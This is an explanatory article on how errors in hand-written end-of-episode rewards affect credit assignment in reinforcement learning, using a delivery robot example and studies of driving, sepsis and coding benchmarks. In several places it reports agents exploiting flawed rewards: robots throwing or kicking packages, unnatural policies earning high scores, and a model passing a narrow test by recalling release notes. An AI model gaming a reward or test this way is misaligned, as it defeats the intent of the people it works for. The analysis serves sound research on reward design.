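# Noise in Hand-Written Episodic Rewards and Its Accumulation in Credit Assignment

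## Episodic rewards and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more reward. In the textbook version, a reward follows every action. In many practical tasks, nobody can say what a single action was worth, so a person writes a rule that scores the whole attempt once it is over. The learning algorithm must then use that one score to work out which actions to encourage, and any error in the score enters the calculation.

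In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot takes a parcel across an office building. It makes 100 decisions, one per second, and then stops. A rule that its operator wrote then gives it one score between 0 and 1, based on whether the parcel arrived, how late it was, and what condition it was in.

At each step $t$ the robot is in a *state* $s_t$ (its position, its battery level, whatever is standing in the corridor) and picks an *action* $a_t$ (turn left, speed up, wait). Its *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. One complete run, with all its states and actions, is an *episode* or *trajectory*, written $\tau$. The number of steps in it is the *horizon* $H$, here 100. A number that arrives after a single action is a *step reward* $r_t$, and the *return* from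 step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless $\gamma = 1$, in which case all rewards count equally. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### One score for the whole run

The *episodic reward* $R(\tau)$ is a single number that scores the whole trajectory and is given at the end. The step reward $r_t$ is 0 for every step before the last, and $r_H = R(\tau)$. The objective becomes $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, the average score over the episodes the policy produces.

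The score may depend on anything that happened on the way. The operator's rule could take off points for bumping into the same door twice, which no single step reveals. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, point out that in the worst case a learner would have to try every possible trajectory to recover such a rule, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. Researchers usually assume something kinder, namely that hidden step rewards exist which roughly add up to the score:

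$$R(\tau) \approx \sum_{t} \hat{R}(s_t, a_t)$$

This suits quantities like the distance a robot has run or the number of products a factory has made. It suits the parcel less well, because a parcel that arrives broken is worth nothing even if it arrives on time.

An episodic reward differs from a *dense* step reward, which would give the robot a number every second, for example based on how many metres closer it got to its destination. A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere but can come at any time, such as one point whenever the robot gets through a locked door. A *delayed* reward arrives some time after the action it is for, such as a mark for each turn that the robot receives 20 steps later. The robot's actual score is both extremely sparse and extremely delayed.

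Papers use "sparse" and "delayed" inconsistently. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves "delayed" for rewards that come only at the end of an episode. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls that case "sparse", using the result of a chess game as an example, and treats well-defined step rewards that arrive late as a separate problem, which usually affects the speed of learning but not the final performance. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls a task sparse if actions rarely affect the outcome, however soon the outcome comes. The number of non-zero rewards is not enough to predict how a task will behave. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), three tasks gave rewards equally rarely, yet the same exploration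 bonus could widen, even out or cancel the differences between network architectures, depending on the task.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from tasks with an artificial episodic reward. Ren and colleagues used simulated walking robots from the MuJoCo physics benchmark, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They hid the rewards that the simulator normally gives at each step and gave their sum at the last step. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with a pendulum and a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a milder version, giving the accumulated sum every three steps.

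In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), standard algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed completely when all the reward was moved to the last step, even though the total was unchanged. This delayed score is the exact sum of the per-step rewards, so it has none of the error that a hand-written end-of-episode rule can introduce. Results on benchmarks built this way are therefore evidence about credit assignment, and only indirectly about hand-written scores.

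### Three ways to spread the score

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each action contributed to the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They find that researchers agree on the informal idea but disagree on how to quantify it.

The most basic of the methods that matter here is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It estimates the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the expected return rises. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain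 $\theta$, so the gradient needs no knowledge of how the building works. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give the result for an episodic reward, which amounts to

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{H} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

After an episode, the method raises the probability of every action in it, in proportion to the final score. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is called the *score vector*, a term from statistics that is unrelated to the robot's score. The method is called "Monte Carlo" because it uses the complete return of a sampled episode.

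With step rewards, weighting each action by $G_t$ works a little better than weighting it by $R(\tau)$, since an action cannot change earlier rewards. With a single reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$, $G_t$ equals $R(\tau)$ at every step, so the two weightings are the same.

Raw scores make clumsy weights. If every delivery scores between 0.6 and 0.9, the formula pushes up every action of every episode, and learning depends on small differences between the pushes. The usual remedy is a *baseline* $b(s)$, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the return and that does not depend on the action. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to one:

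$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A natural baseline is the value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then the *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. $V^\pi$ is unknown in practice, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict it.

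A critic also makes it possible to learn before the episode is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the prediction $V(s)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A state is worth the reward just received plus the predicted worth of the place it led to. The gap between target and prediction, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, serves as an estimate of the advantage. Using the critic's own prediction in place of the rest of the observed return is called *bootstrapping*.

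For the delivery robot, $r$ is zero for the first 99 steps, so the targets there consist entirely of predictions, and the score enters only at step 100. In the simplest version, the values are stored in a table and start at zero, the robot takes the same route every time, and it updates each state's value as it leaves that state. The score then takes 100 episodes to reach the first state.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one-step TD and Monte Carlo as the two ends of a range. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, can use any point in this range, set by its parameter $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ relies more on the critic, which typically makes the estimates steadier but also introduces the critic's errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the full return minus the baseline.

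Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It comes from the DeepSeekMath work on language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The algorithm runs a group of $N$ episodes from the same starting point and compares their scores:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_N)}$$

An episode that scores above the group's average gets positive credit, and every action in it gets the same amount. Suppose the robot makes the same delivery four times and scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so all 100 actions of the best run receive +1.41, all 100 actions of the worst run receive −1.41, and the 200 actions of the other two runs receive zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the best and worst runs'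 actions receive +0.2 and −0.2. If all four runs score the same, the robot learns nothing from them.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO without its clipping and penalty terms as REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline. They prove that every action in an episode gets equal credit when the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$. In their setting, each action is a token, a fragment of text, so the decisive step of a calculation gets the same credit as the filler around it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that scores intermediate steps and can assign different credit to different tokens, but this version requires a source for those scores.

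### Why an exact score is not enough

Even if the operator's rule is perfect, the robot gets only one number for 100 decisions. Suppose it takes the wrong lift at step 12, does everything right afterwards, and scores 0.5 because it arrives late. GRPO and REINFORCE with a constant baseline both give step 12 the same weight as the other 99 steps.

*TACO* (2026) describes this in language-model agents that call software tools, where a correct early call is penalized whenever a later call spoils the answer, and a useless call earns credit whenever the run ends well. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that such runs last 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

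These misallocations cancel on average. Good actions turn up more often in good runs, and the REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many episodes is the true gradient. With an exact score, the problem is mostly the number of episodes needed. Liu and colleagues note that it takes a huge number to pick out the subtle influence of one action on the final reward. Zhang grants that equal credit, though crude, works for shorter trajectories.

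Wei and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, with three PPO settings that relied on the critic to different degrees. They varied the episode length on their pendulum and HalfCheetah tasks, where the score contains no error. With 5-step episodes, Dr. GRPO outperformed all three PPO settings from small batches onward (4 episodes per update on the pendulum, 16 on HalfCheetah). With 200-step episodes on the pendulum, it needed about 65,000 episodes per update to overtake the PPO setting that relied most on its critic, and it only drew level with the other two. On HalfCheetah at 200 steps, two of the three PPO settings were still ahead at the largest batch tested. So the critic is useful on long episodes, even though it has to learn from the same end-of-episode scores.

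Besides length, credit assignment is complicated by actions whose value depends on later decisions. In a task used by Pignatelli and colleagues, the agent must pick up a key and, much later, open a door with it. Picking up the key is worth something only if the agent goes on to open the door. In other tasks, the steps in between are irrelevant and the method has to ignore them, which is difficult because most methods give credit to whatever happened just before the success. The agent must also succeed at least once before there is any success to assign credit for, and when training fails, it is often hard to tell whether exploration or credit assignment caused the problem.

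If the records are incomplete, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine how much credit an action deserves. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to the robot. The floor is wet on half the days, but the log does not record it. The robot takes the long route on wet days and the short route on dry days, and it always scores 1. If the short route would have failed on wet days and the long route was always safe, the long route is better by half a point on average. If instead the long route would have failed on dry days and the short route was always safe, the long route is worse by half a point. The log is identical in both cases, so even the sign of the credit cannot be determined from it. A robot that chose its route at random would soon find out. An experimenter could also find out by restoring the same state and trying the other action, which is easy in many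 simulators but mostly impossible in a real building.

All of these difficulties arise even when the score is correct. A real operator's rule will sometimes be wrong, either at random or in a consistent direction, and the case against hand-written episodic rewards then rests on three claims. The first is that to write the rule, the operator must already understand the system well enough to know what a good delivery looks like and what can go wrong on the way. The second is that when credit assignment spreads the score over 100 actions, it copies the error to each of them, or the errors add up along the way. The third is that the trained robot ends up delivering parcels worse than it would have with a correct score, rather than just taking longer to become as good. Each claim needs its own evidence, since an error that reaches all 100 actions of one episode may still average out over 10,000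 episodes.

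## What a designer must know to write an episodic reward

Before the delivery robot's first trip, its operator must decide which outcomes count, how to measure them, how much each one matters, where to set the pass marks and when the run ends. Each decision requires some knowledge of the building, the parcels or the recipients, and each can introduce a different kind of error.

### Five decisions

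Some of the best evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied the reward functions of 10 of them in detail. These functions give a reward at every step, but Knox and colleagues checked whether the total over a whole drive made sense, so their findings also apply to episodic rewards.

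To choose which outcomes to include in the reward, the designer must know everything the agent can affect. For a car, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. If the reward covers progress but omits comfort, nothing in it discourages the hard acceleration that passengers dislike. The designer can also count an outcome twice, for example by penalizing a dent both as a collision and as a repair cost.

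The designer must then know how to observe each outcome. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write rewards. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch. One trained robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also watched videos of trained robots and judged whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Success in those tasks depends on quantities like force and speed, which are hard to judge from a video. The study was small and had no outside raters, but an operator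 who checks parcels by photograph would have the same trouble detecting a cracked vase.

Weighting the outcomes takes knowledge of what people would accept in exchange for what. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives safely. Presumably everyone would rank these in that order, from worst to best. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough detail for the comparison, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. For a finer test, they calculated the probability of success $p$ at which setting out is exactly as good as staying put:

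$$R(\tau_{\text{parked}}) = p\,R(\tau_{\text{arrive}}) + (1-p)\,R(\tau_{\text{crash}})$$

Suppose the delivery robot scores 0 for knocking somebody over and 1 for a perfect delivery. Then $p$ is the score for staying in the charging bay. If the operator sets $p$ to 0.5, a robot that knocks somebody over on almost half its trips still scores better on average by setting out. An operator who accepts one accident in 10,000 trips has to set $p$ to 0.9999. Every delivery worth making, late or on time, must then score between 0.9999 and 1, and an error of 0.01 in the score is 100 times as large as that range.

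Even under the strictest of the nine driving rewards, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where crashes matter less. Lenient penalties also have a practical use, because a half-trained car that is penalized heavily for crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

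To set a threshold, a designer must know what the agent can achieve. Suppose a delivery passes only if it takes less than 60 seconds, but the lift ride alone takes 70. Every run fails, so all the scores are the same and GRPO gives every action zero credit. With a limit of 100 seconds, every run that arrives passes, so the reward doesn't favor faster deliveries.

To decide when the episode ends, the designer must know how long the consequences take to appear. If the run ends when the robot puts the parcel down, the score won't reflect that a colleague trips over it a minute later. The designer must also know whether the agent can end the episode itself. If an accident stops the run with a flat score of 0.3, while each second of lateness subtracts 0.02, a robot that is 40 seconds late scores higher by driving into a wall than by finishing the delivery. Researchers often leave such details out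 of their papers. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

### Sepsis and the meaning of recovery

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and septic shock is its most severe complication. In *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021) trained a treatment policy on hospital records from a large US healthcare system. The records covered 2,964 visits with septic shock and 2,964 without. The policy used 22 features, such as vital signs and lab results, to choose between no treatment, oxygen control, an anti-infection drug and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The reward followed rules based on the stages of sepsis, written with guidance from experts, and was given when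 the patient went into shock or recovered at the end of the stay.

Doctors find it hard to agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and the guidelines keep changing. Scoring the outcome avoids that dispute because the score doesn't depend on which drug the patient received. Sanz Ausin and colleagues consider patient outcomes the most appropriate reward in healthcare, partly because a patient's health is difficult to assess from moment to moment and a treatment that helps in the short term may not help in the long run.

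The designer still has to define recovery. Sanz Ausin and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Norman and colleagues of 633,407 hospitalizations at 3,315 hospitals, which found that 28.7% of sepsis survivors were readmitted within 30 days. A rule that counts every discharge as a success would give the full reward for all of these patients.

The 28.7% figure suggests that the choice of end point could change the score for more than a quarter of survivors. It is not the reward's error rate, because some patients return for reasons unrelated to their earlier treatment and others get worse at home without returning. An episode that ran until 30 days after discharge would include the readmissions, but also everything else that happened to the patients at home, most of which the hospital cannot affect. Choosing between the two end points takes medical knowledge. Sanz Ausin and colleagues add that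 imperfect sensors and incomplete measurements make the reward noisy even under a fixed definition.

### Tests that decide whether code works

For a language model that writes software, the obvious episodic reward is whether the finished code passes a set of tests. The tests serve as a *verifier*, researchers' term for a program or model that checks an outcome and returns pass or fail as the reward. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, uses the same kind of check. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must repair the fault without seeing the tests. It passes only if the tests for the new behaviour succeed and the tests for the old behaviour still do. The benchmark is for evaluation, but developers also use such tests as training rewards.

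Three experts checked each of the 500 problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both.

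In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

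These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail flawed problems than sound ones. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken, and OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, which favoured the model because an incomplete repair could pass.

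The people who wrote these tests knew their own software. According to OpenAI, developers write such tests to validate one specific change, whereas a fair success check has to accept any correct solution. To write a fair check, a developer has to anticipate repairs that nobody has thought of yet, as well as incomplete ones that look finished.

A narrow test can also reward the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If developers used this test in training, they would reward the model for recalling what the original programmer did.

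### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward in a one-hour session. All had experience in reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score for the episode is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

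Of the 30 participants, 53% chose rewards that failed to encode the task, because in at least some layouts of the grid the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the one that kept the agent fed. One participant gave +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent could earn the most reward by standing at the water and drinking forever. When choosing rewards, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed at that moment, and only 30% remarked on how the rewards would add up.

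All these mistakes are in the step rewards. Booth and colleagues supplied the score for the whole episode themselves, and the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger, which adds up to that score. Even so, 97% of the participants added hints about how to reach the goal. The study is good evidence that dense rewards are hard to write, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of writing the episodic score. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that writing such a score is a challenging problem in itself in many tasks.

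In practice, designers mostly work by trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. All eight of the driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. This approach risks fitting the reward to a single algorithm. Of the 22 participants Booth and colleagues could check for this, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

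Trial and error also weakens the claim that the designer needs *prior* knowledge. An operator who sees the robot throw a parcel learns that the rule should have penalized throwing. Knox and colleagues accept this as a good reason to change a reward, as long as the change reflects a better understanding of the task. Trial and error is much less useful when the fault is hard to spot, or in a hospital, where the first bad policy could kill someone. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating a reward function except Knox and colleagues' list of manual checks. It considers at least one of those checks impractical to do by hand in a domain that complex.

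### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each one, keeps the best and has the model revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a Eureka run in which the task was to press a button. The best of eight candidates produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never did. Eureka uses the benchmark's own score to pick the best candidate, so a person still has to write the success check, even though the language model writes the dense reward.

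In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced that score with a model that compares videos of the trained agent with a written instruction. On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, their system succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka and 74% for the dense rewards written by the benchmark's human designers. On four harder tasks with a humanoid robot, Eureka succeeded 52% of the time, their system 42%, and the human-written rewards less than 10%.

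Eureka's robots often succeeded by throwing or kicking a package they were supposed to push. When another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the behaviour on the four humanoid tasks matched the instructions, Eureka averaged 0.47 out of 1 and the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70.

Lee and colleagues had to write the instructions for the humanoid tasks because the benchmark had none. For the package task, they specified that the robot should walk up to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Much of the knowledge of what a good delivery looks like therefore still came from people, in English instead of code. The model seems to have contributed a little. In their illustration of the method, it changed the instruction from pushing the package to pushing it gently.

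*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that systems of this kind can do quite well without a hand-written score. A method that never used the benchmark's reward came second overall, behind a version that differed only in using that reward to rank candidates. But the paper measured performance with the benchmark's rewards, which have faults too. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much reward.

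Generated rewards also fail outright fairly often. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that on 20 robot-hand tasks, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and another 10.4% let the agent collect a high reward while failing the task. These figures come from the developers of a competing method.

### When a plain success check is enough

Much of this literature treats step rewards as the part that requires expertise. Sanz Ausin and colleagues call expert-designed step rewards labour-intensive, expensive and domain-specific. Booth and colleagues describe the plain success measure as aligned with the task but hard to learn from. Papers often assume that the designer already has the episodic score. Knox and colleagues criticise this assumption and count only four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on designing a reward without a known performance measure.

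Rewarding only the final result is reasonable for board games. Programs that learn chess or Go receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules define these results and when the game ends, a computer can recognize them without error, and no sequence of legal moves causes harm. The designer needs to know the rules but doesn't need to play well. Step rewards would also require the designer to judge which positions are good.

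Outside games, a plain check needs similarly little knowledge if the result is visible at the end, the checker recognizes every acceptable result, and the route to it doesn't matter. When a robot delivers a parcel to the right desk, the result is visible, but the route matters because the robot could have thrown it there. The software tests don't recognize every acceptable result, and the result of sepsis treatment isn't visible at discharge. In cases like these, the claim that an episodic reward requires knowledge of the system is well supported, although the designer can acquire some of that knowledge after training has begun.

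A check that is easy to write may still be too hard to learn from. Lee and colleagues also trained agents using only the benchmarks' success checks, which gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise. These agents succeeded 17% of the time on the tabletop tasks and never on the humanoid ones. A designer in this position will want to give partial credit, which requires knowing more about the system. If the operator gives the robot 0.3 for reaching the recipient's floor, a robot that meets the recipient in the lobby doesn't get those points, even though it delivers the parcel sooner.

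## Random noise, bias, flipped outcomes and outside events

Suppose the delivery robot scores 0.8 for a run that deserved 0.7. The clock may have misread the time, or the rule may overrate every delivery that goes through the lobby. If the clock is fast as often as it is slow, its errors cancel over many runs, but the lobby error recurs every time the robot takes that route. Kinds of error therefore differ in whether averaging the gradient over more episodes removes them.

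Let $R(\tau)$ be the score the run deserved and $\tilde{R}(\tau)$ the score the robot received.

### Errors that average out

*Reward noise* is random error that averages to zero, whatever the robot did. It can enter once per episode, for example because the recipient who rates the delivery happens to be in a good or bad mood:

$$\tilde{R}(\tau) = R(\tau) + \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \tau] = 0$$

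It can also enter at every step, for example if the score adds up 100 readings from a jolt sensor and each reading has its own error $\eta_t$. Either way, the policy gradient multiplies the noise by score vectors, and the product averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \tau] \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = 0$$

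In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove this for independent errors at each step and bound the extra variance by a term inversely proportional to the number of episodes.

The noise has to average to zero for every kind of run, not just overall. Suppose the recipient's rating is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, but the form caps ratings at 1. A delivery worth 0.5 still gets 0.5 on average, but a delivery worth 0.95 gets either 1 or 0.85, which averages 0.925. The best deliveries therefore lose credit, however many episodes are collected.

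Outside events can have the same effect as noise even when the score is correct. *Exogenous variation* means real changes in the reward that come from events the agent's actions cannot affect. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mobile phone network, where the reward is minus the number of users with too little bandwidth. That number depends on the network settings, which the agent controls, but also on where the customers are, on news and traffic accidents, and on atmospheric conditions. They split the state into a part $x$ that evolves regardless of the agent and a remainder $e$, and assume that the reward splits as well:

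$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e, x, a)$$

No policy can change the expected total of $r_{\text{exo}}$, so a policy that is optimal for $r_{\text{end}}$ alone is also optimal for the whole reward.

The outside part still makes it harder to see what an action did. If crowds in the lifts delay every delivery on Fridays, a good run on a Friday can score less than a poor run on a Sunday. Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that

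$$N \geq \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\text{return}]}{\delta\, \epsilon^2}$$

episodes are enough to estimate a policy's average return to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing by more. Suppose the robot's return has a standard deviation of 0.1 without the crowds, and the crowds independently add variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance rises from 0.01 to 0.10. To get within 0.02 with 95% probability, the bound asks for 500 episodes without the crowds and 5,000 with them. Chebyshev's inequality is crude, so fewer would probably do in both cases, but the tenfold difference comes directly from the variances.

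An operator can tell exogenous variation from measurement noise by scoring the same run again. If ten recipients rate the same delivery, averaging their ratings cancels out their moods, but a delay caused by crowds affects all ten ratings. Averaging out the effect of crowds requires more runs, unless the learning method can subtract it.

This applies only to the part of the reward that the outside event changes by the same amount whatever the robot does. If the crowds on Fridays make the ramp faster than the lift, they also change which action is best, and the robot has to learn that.

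### Bias

*Reward bias* is error that doesn't average out and that depends on what the agent does. Timor and colleagues model it as an amount $b(s_t, a_t)$ added to each step reward. Without discounting, the total bias that the policy collects in an average episode is

$$B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t b(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

REINFORCE then estimates $\nabla J + \nabla B$ instead of $\nabla J$. In effect, it is an accurate method for maximizing the wrong quantity. Let $\tilde{g}^{(1)}$ be the estimate from a single episode and $\tilde{g}$ the average over $K$ episodes. Proposition 2 of the paper gives the expected squared error:

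$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{g} - \nabla J \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}[\tilde{g}^{(1)}] + \lVert \nabla B(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Only the first term contains $K$. Suppose the variance from one episode is 100 and $\lVert \nabla B \rVert^2$ is 0.01. With 100 episodes, the variance term is 1 and the bias would go unnoticed. With 10,000 episodes the two terms are equal, and with a million the bias term is 100 times the variance term. The same argument applies to a single score at the end of the episode, with $B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[b(\tau)]$, where $b(\tau)$ is the average error for runs like $\tau$.

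Only the gradient of $B$ appears in the formula, so a bias does harm only if its average size depends on the robot's policy. A rule that overrates every delivery by 0.05 has $B = 0.05$ under every policy, so its gradient is zero. If the rule overrates only deliveries through the lobby, $B$ is 0.05 times the probability of going through the lobby, and training pushes the robot towards the lobby.

A constant error at every step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. If the rule gives 0.001 too much reward per second and the robot decides when to finish, a 100-second run receives 0.04 more than a 60-second run only because it took longer.

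### Flipped outcomes

Many episodic rewards are a plain pass (1) or fail (0), so any error flips the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes these flips with two rates. The *false-negative rate* $e_+$ is the probability that a run that deserved 1 gets 0, and the *false-positive rate* $e_-$ is the probability that a run that deserved 0 gets 1. These errors don't average to zero, because a flip can only lower a good run's reward or raise a bad run's. Earlier work on noisy rewards had generally assumed noise that does average to zero.

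If both rates are constant, a run's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid \tau] = (1 - e_+)\,R(\tau) + e_-\,(1 - R(\tau)) = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,R(\tau)$$

The $e_-$ at the front is the same for every run, so it adds nothing to the gradient. What remains is the true gradient times a constant:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}] = (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

Suppose a camera checks whether the parcel arrived intact. It fails 20% of the good deliveries because of glare, and it passes 10% of the bad ones. This leaves $1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$, or 70%, of the signal. If one route succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, the camera passes 52% and 38% of their runs, so the difference between the routes shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14.

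In the terms of Proposition 2, the bias is $\nabla B = -(e_+ + e_-)\nabla J$, which points exactly against the true gradient. More episodes won't restore the missing 30%, but the estimate still points in the right direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a larger learning rate can make up for a smaller gradient. The larger learning rate also magnifies the random fluctuations, so the robot needs roughly twice as many episodes ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$) for the same precision. An operator who knows the two rates can correct the score itself.

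If the rates add up to 1, the expected gradient is zero. For example, if a camera passes 40% of the good deliveries and 40% of the bad ones ($e_+ = 0.6$, $e_- = 0.4$), its verdicts carry no information about whether a delivery was good. If the rates add up to more than 1, the gradient reverses, so a camera that passes 30% of the good deliveries and 60% of the bad ones trains the robot to break parcels.

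*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training, notes that the factor is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the flips change too. With the camera's rates and a very large group, the difference in credit between a good and a bad run shrinks to 70% of its noise-free size when half the runs should pass, and to 47% when nine in ten should.

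### Error rates that depend on behaviour

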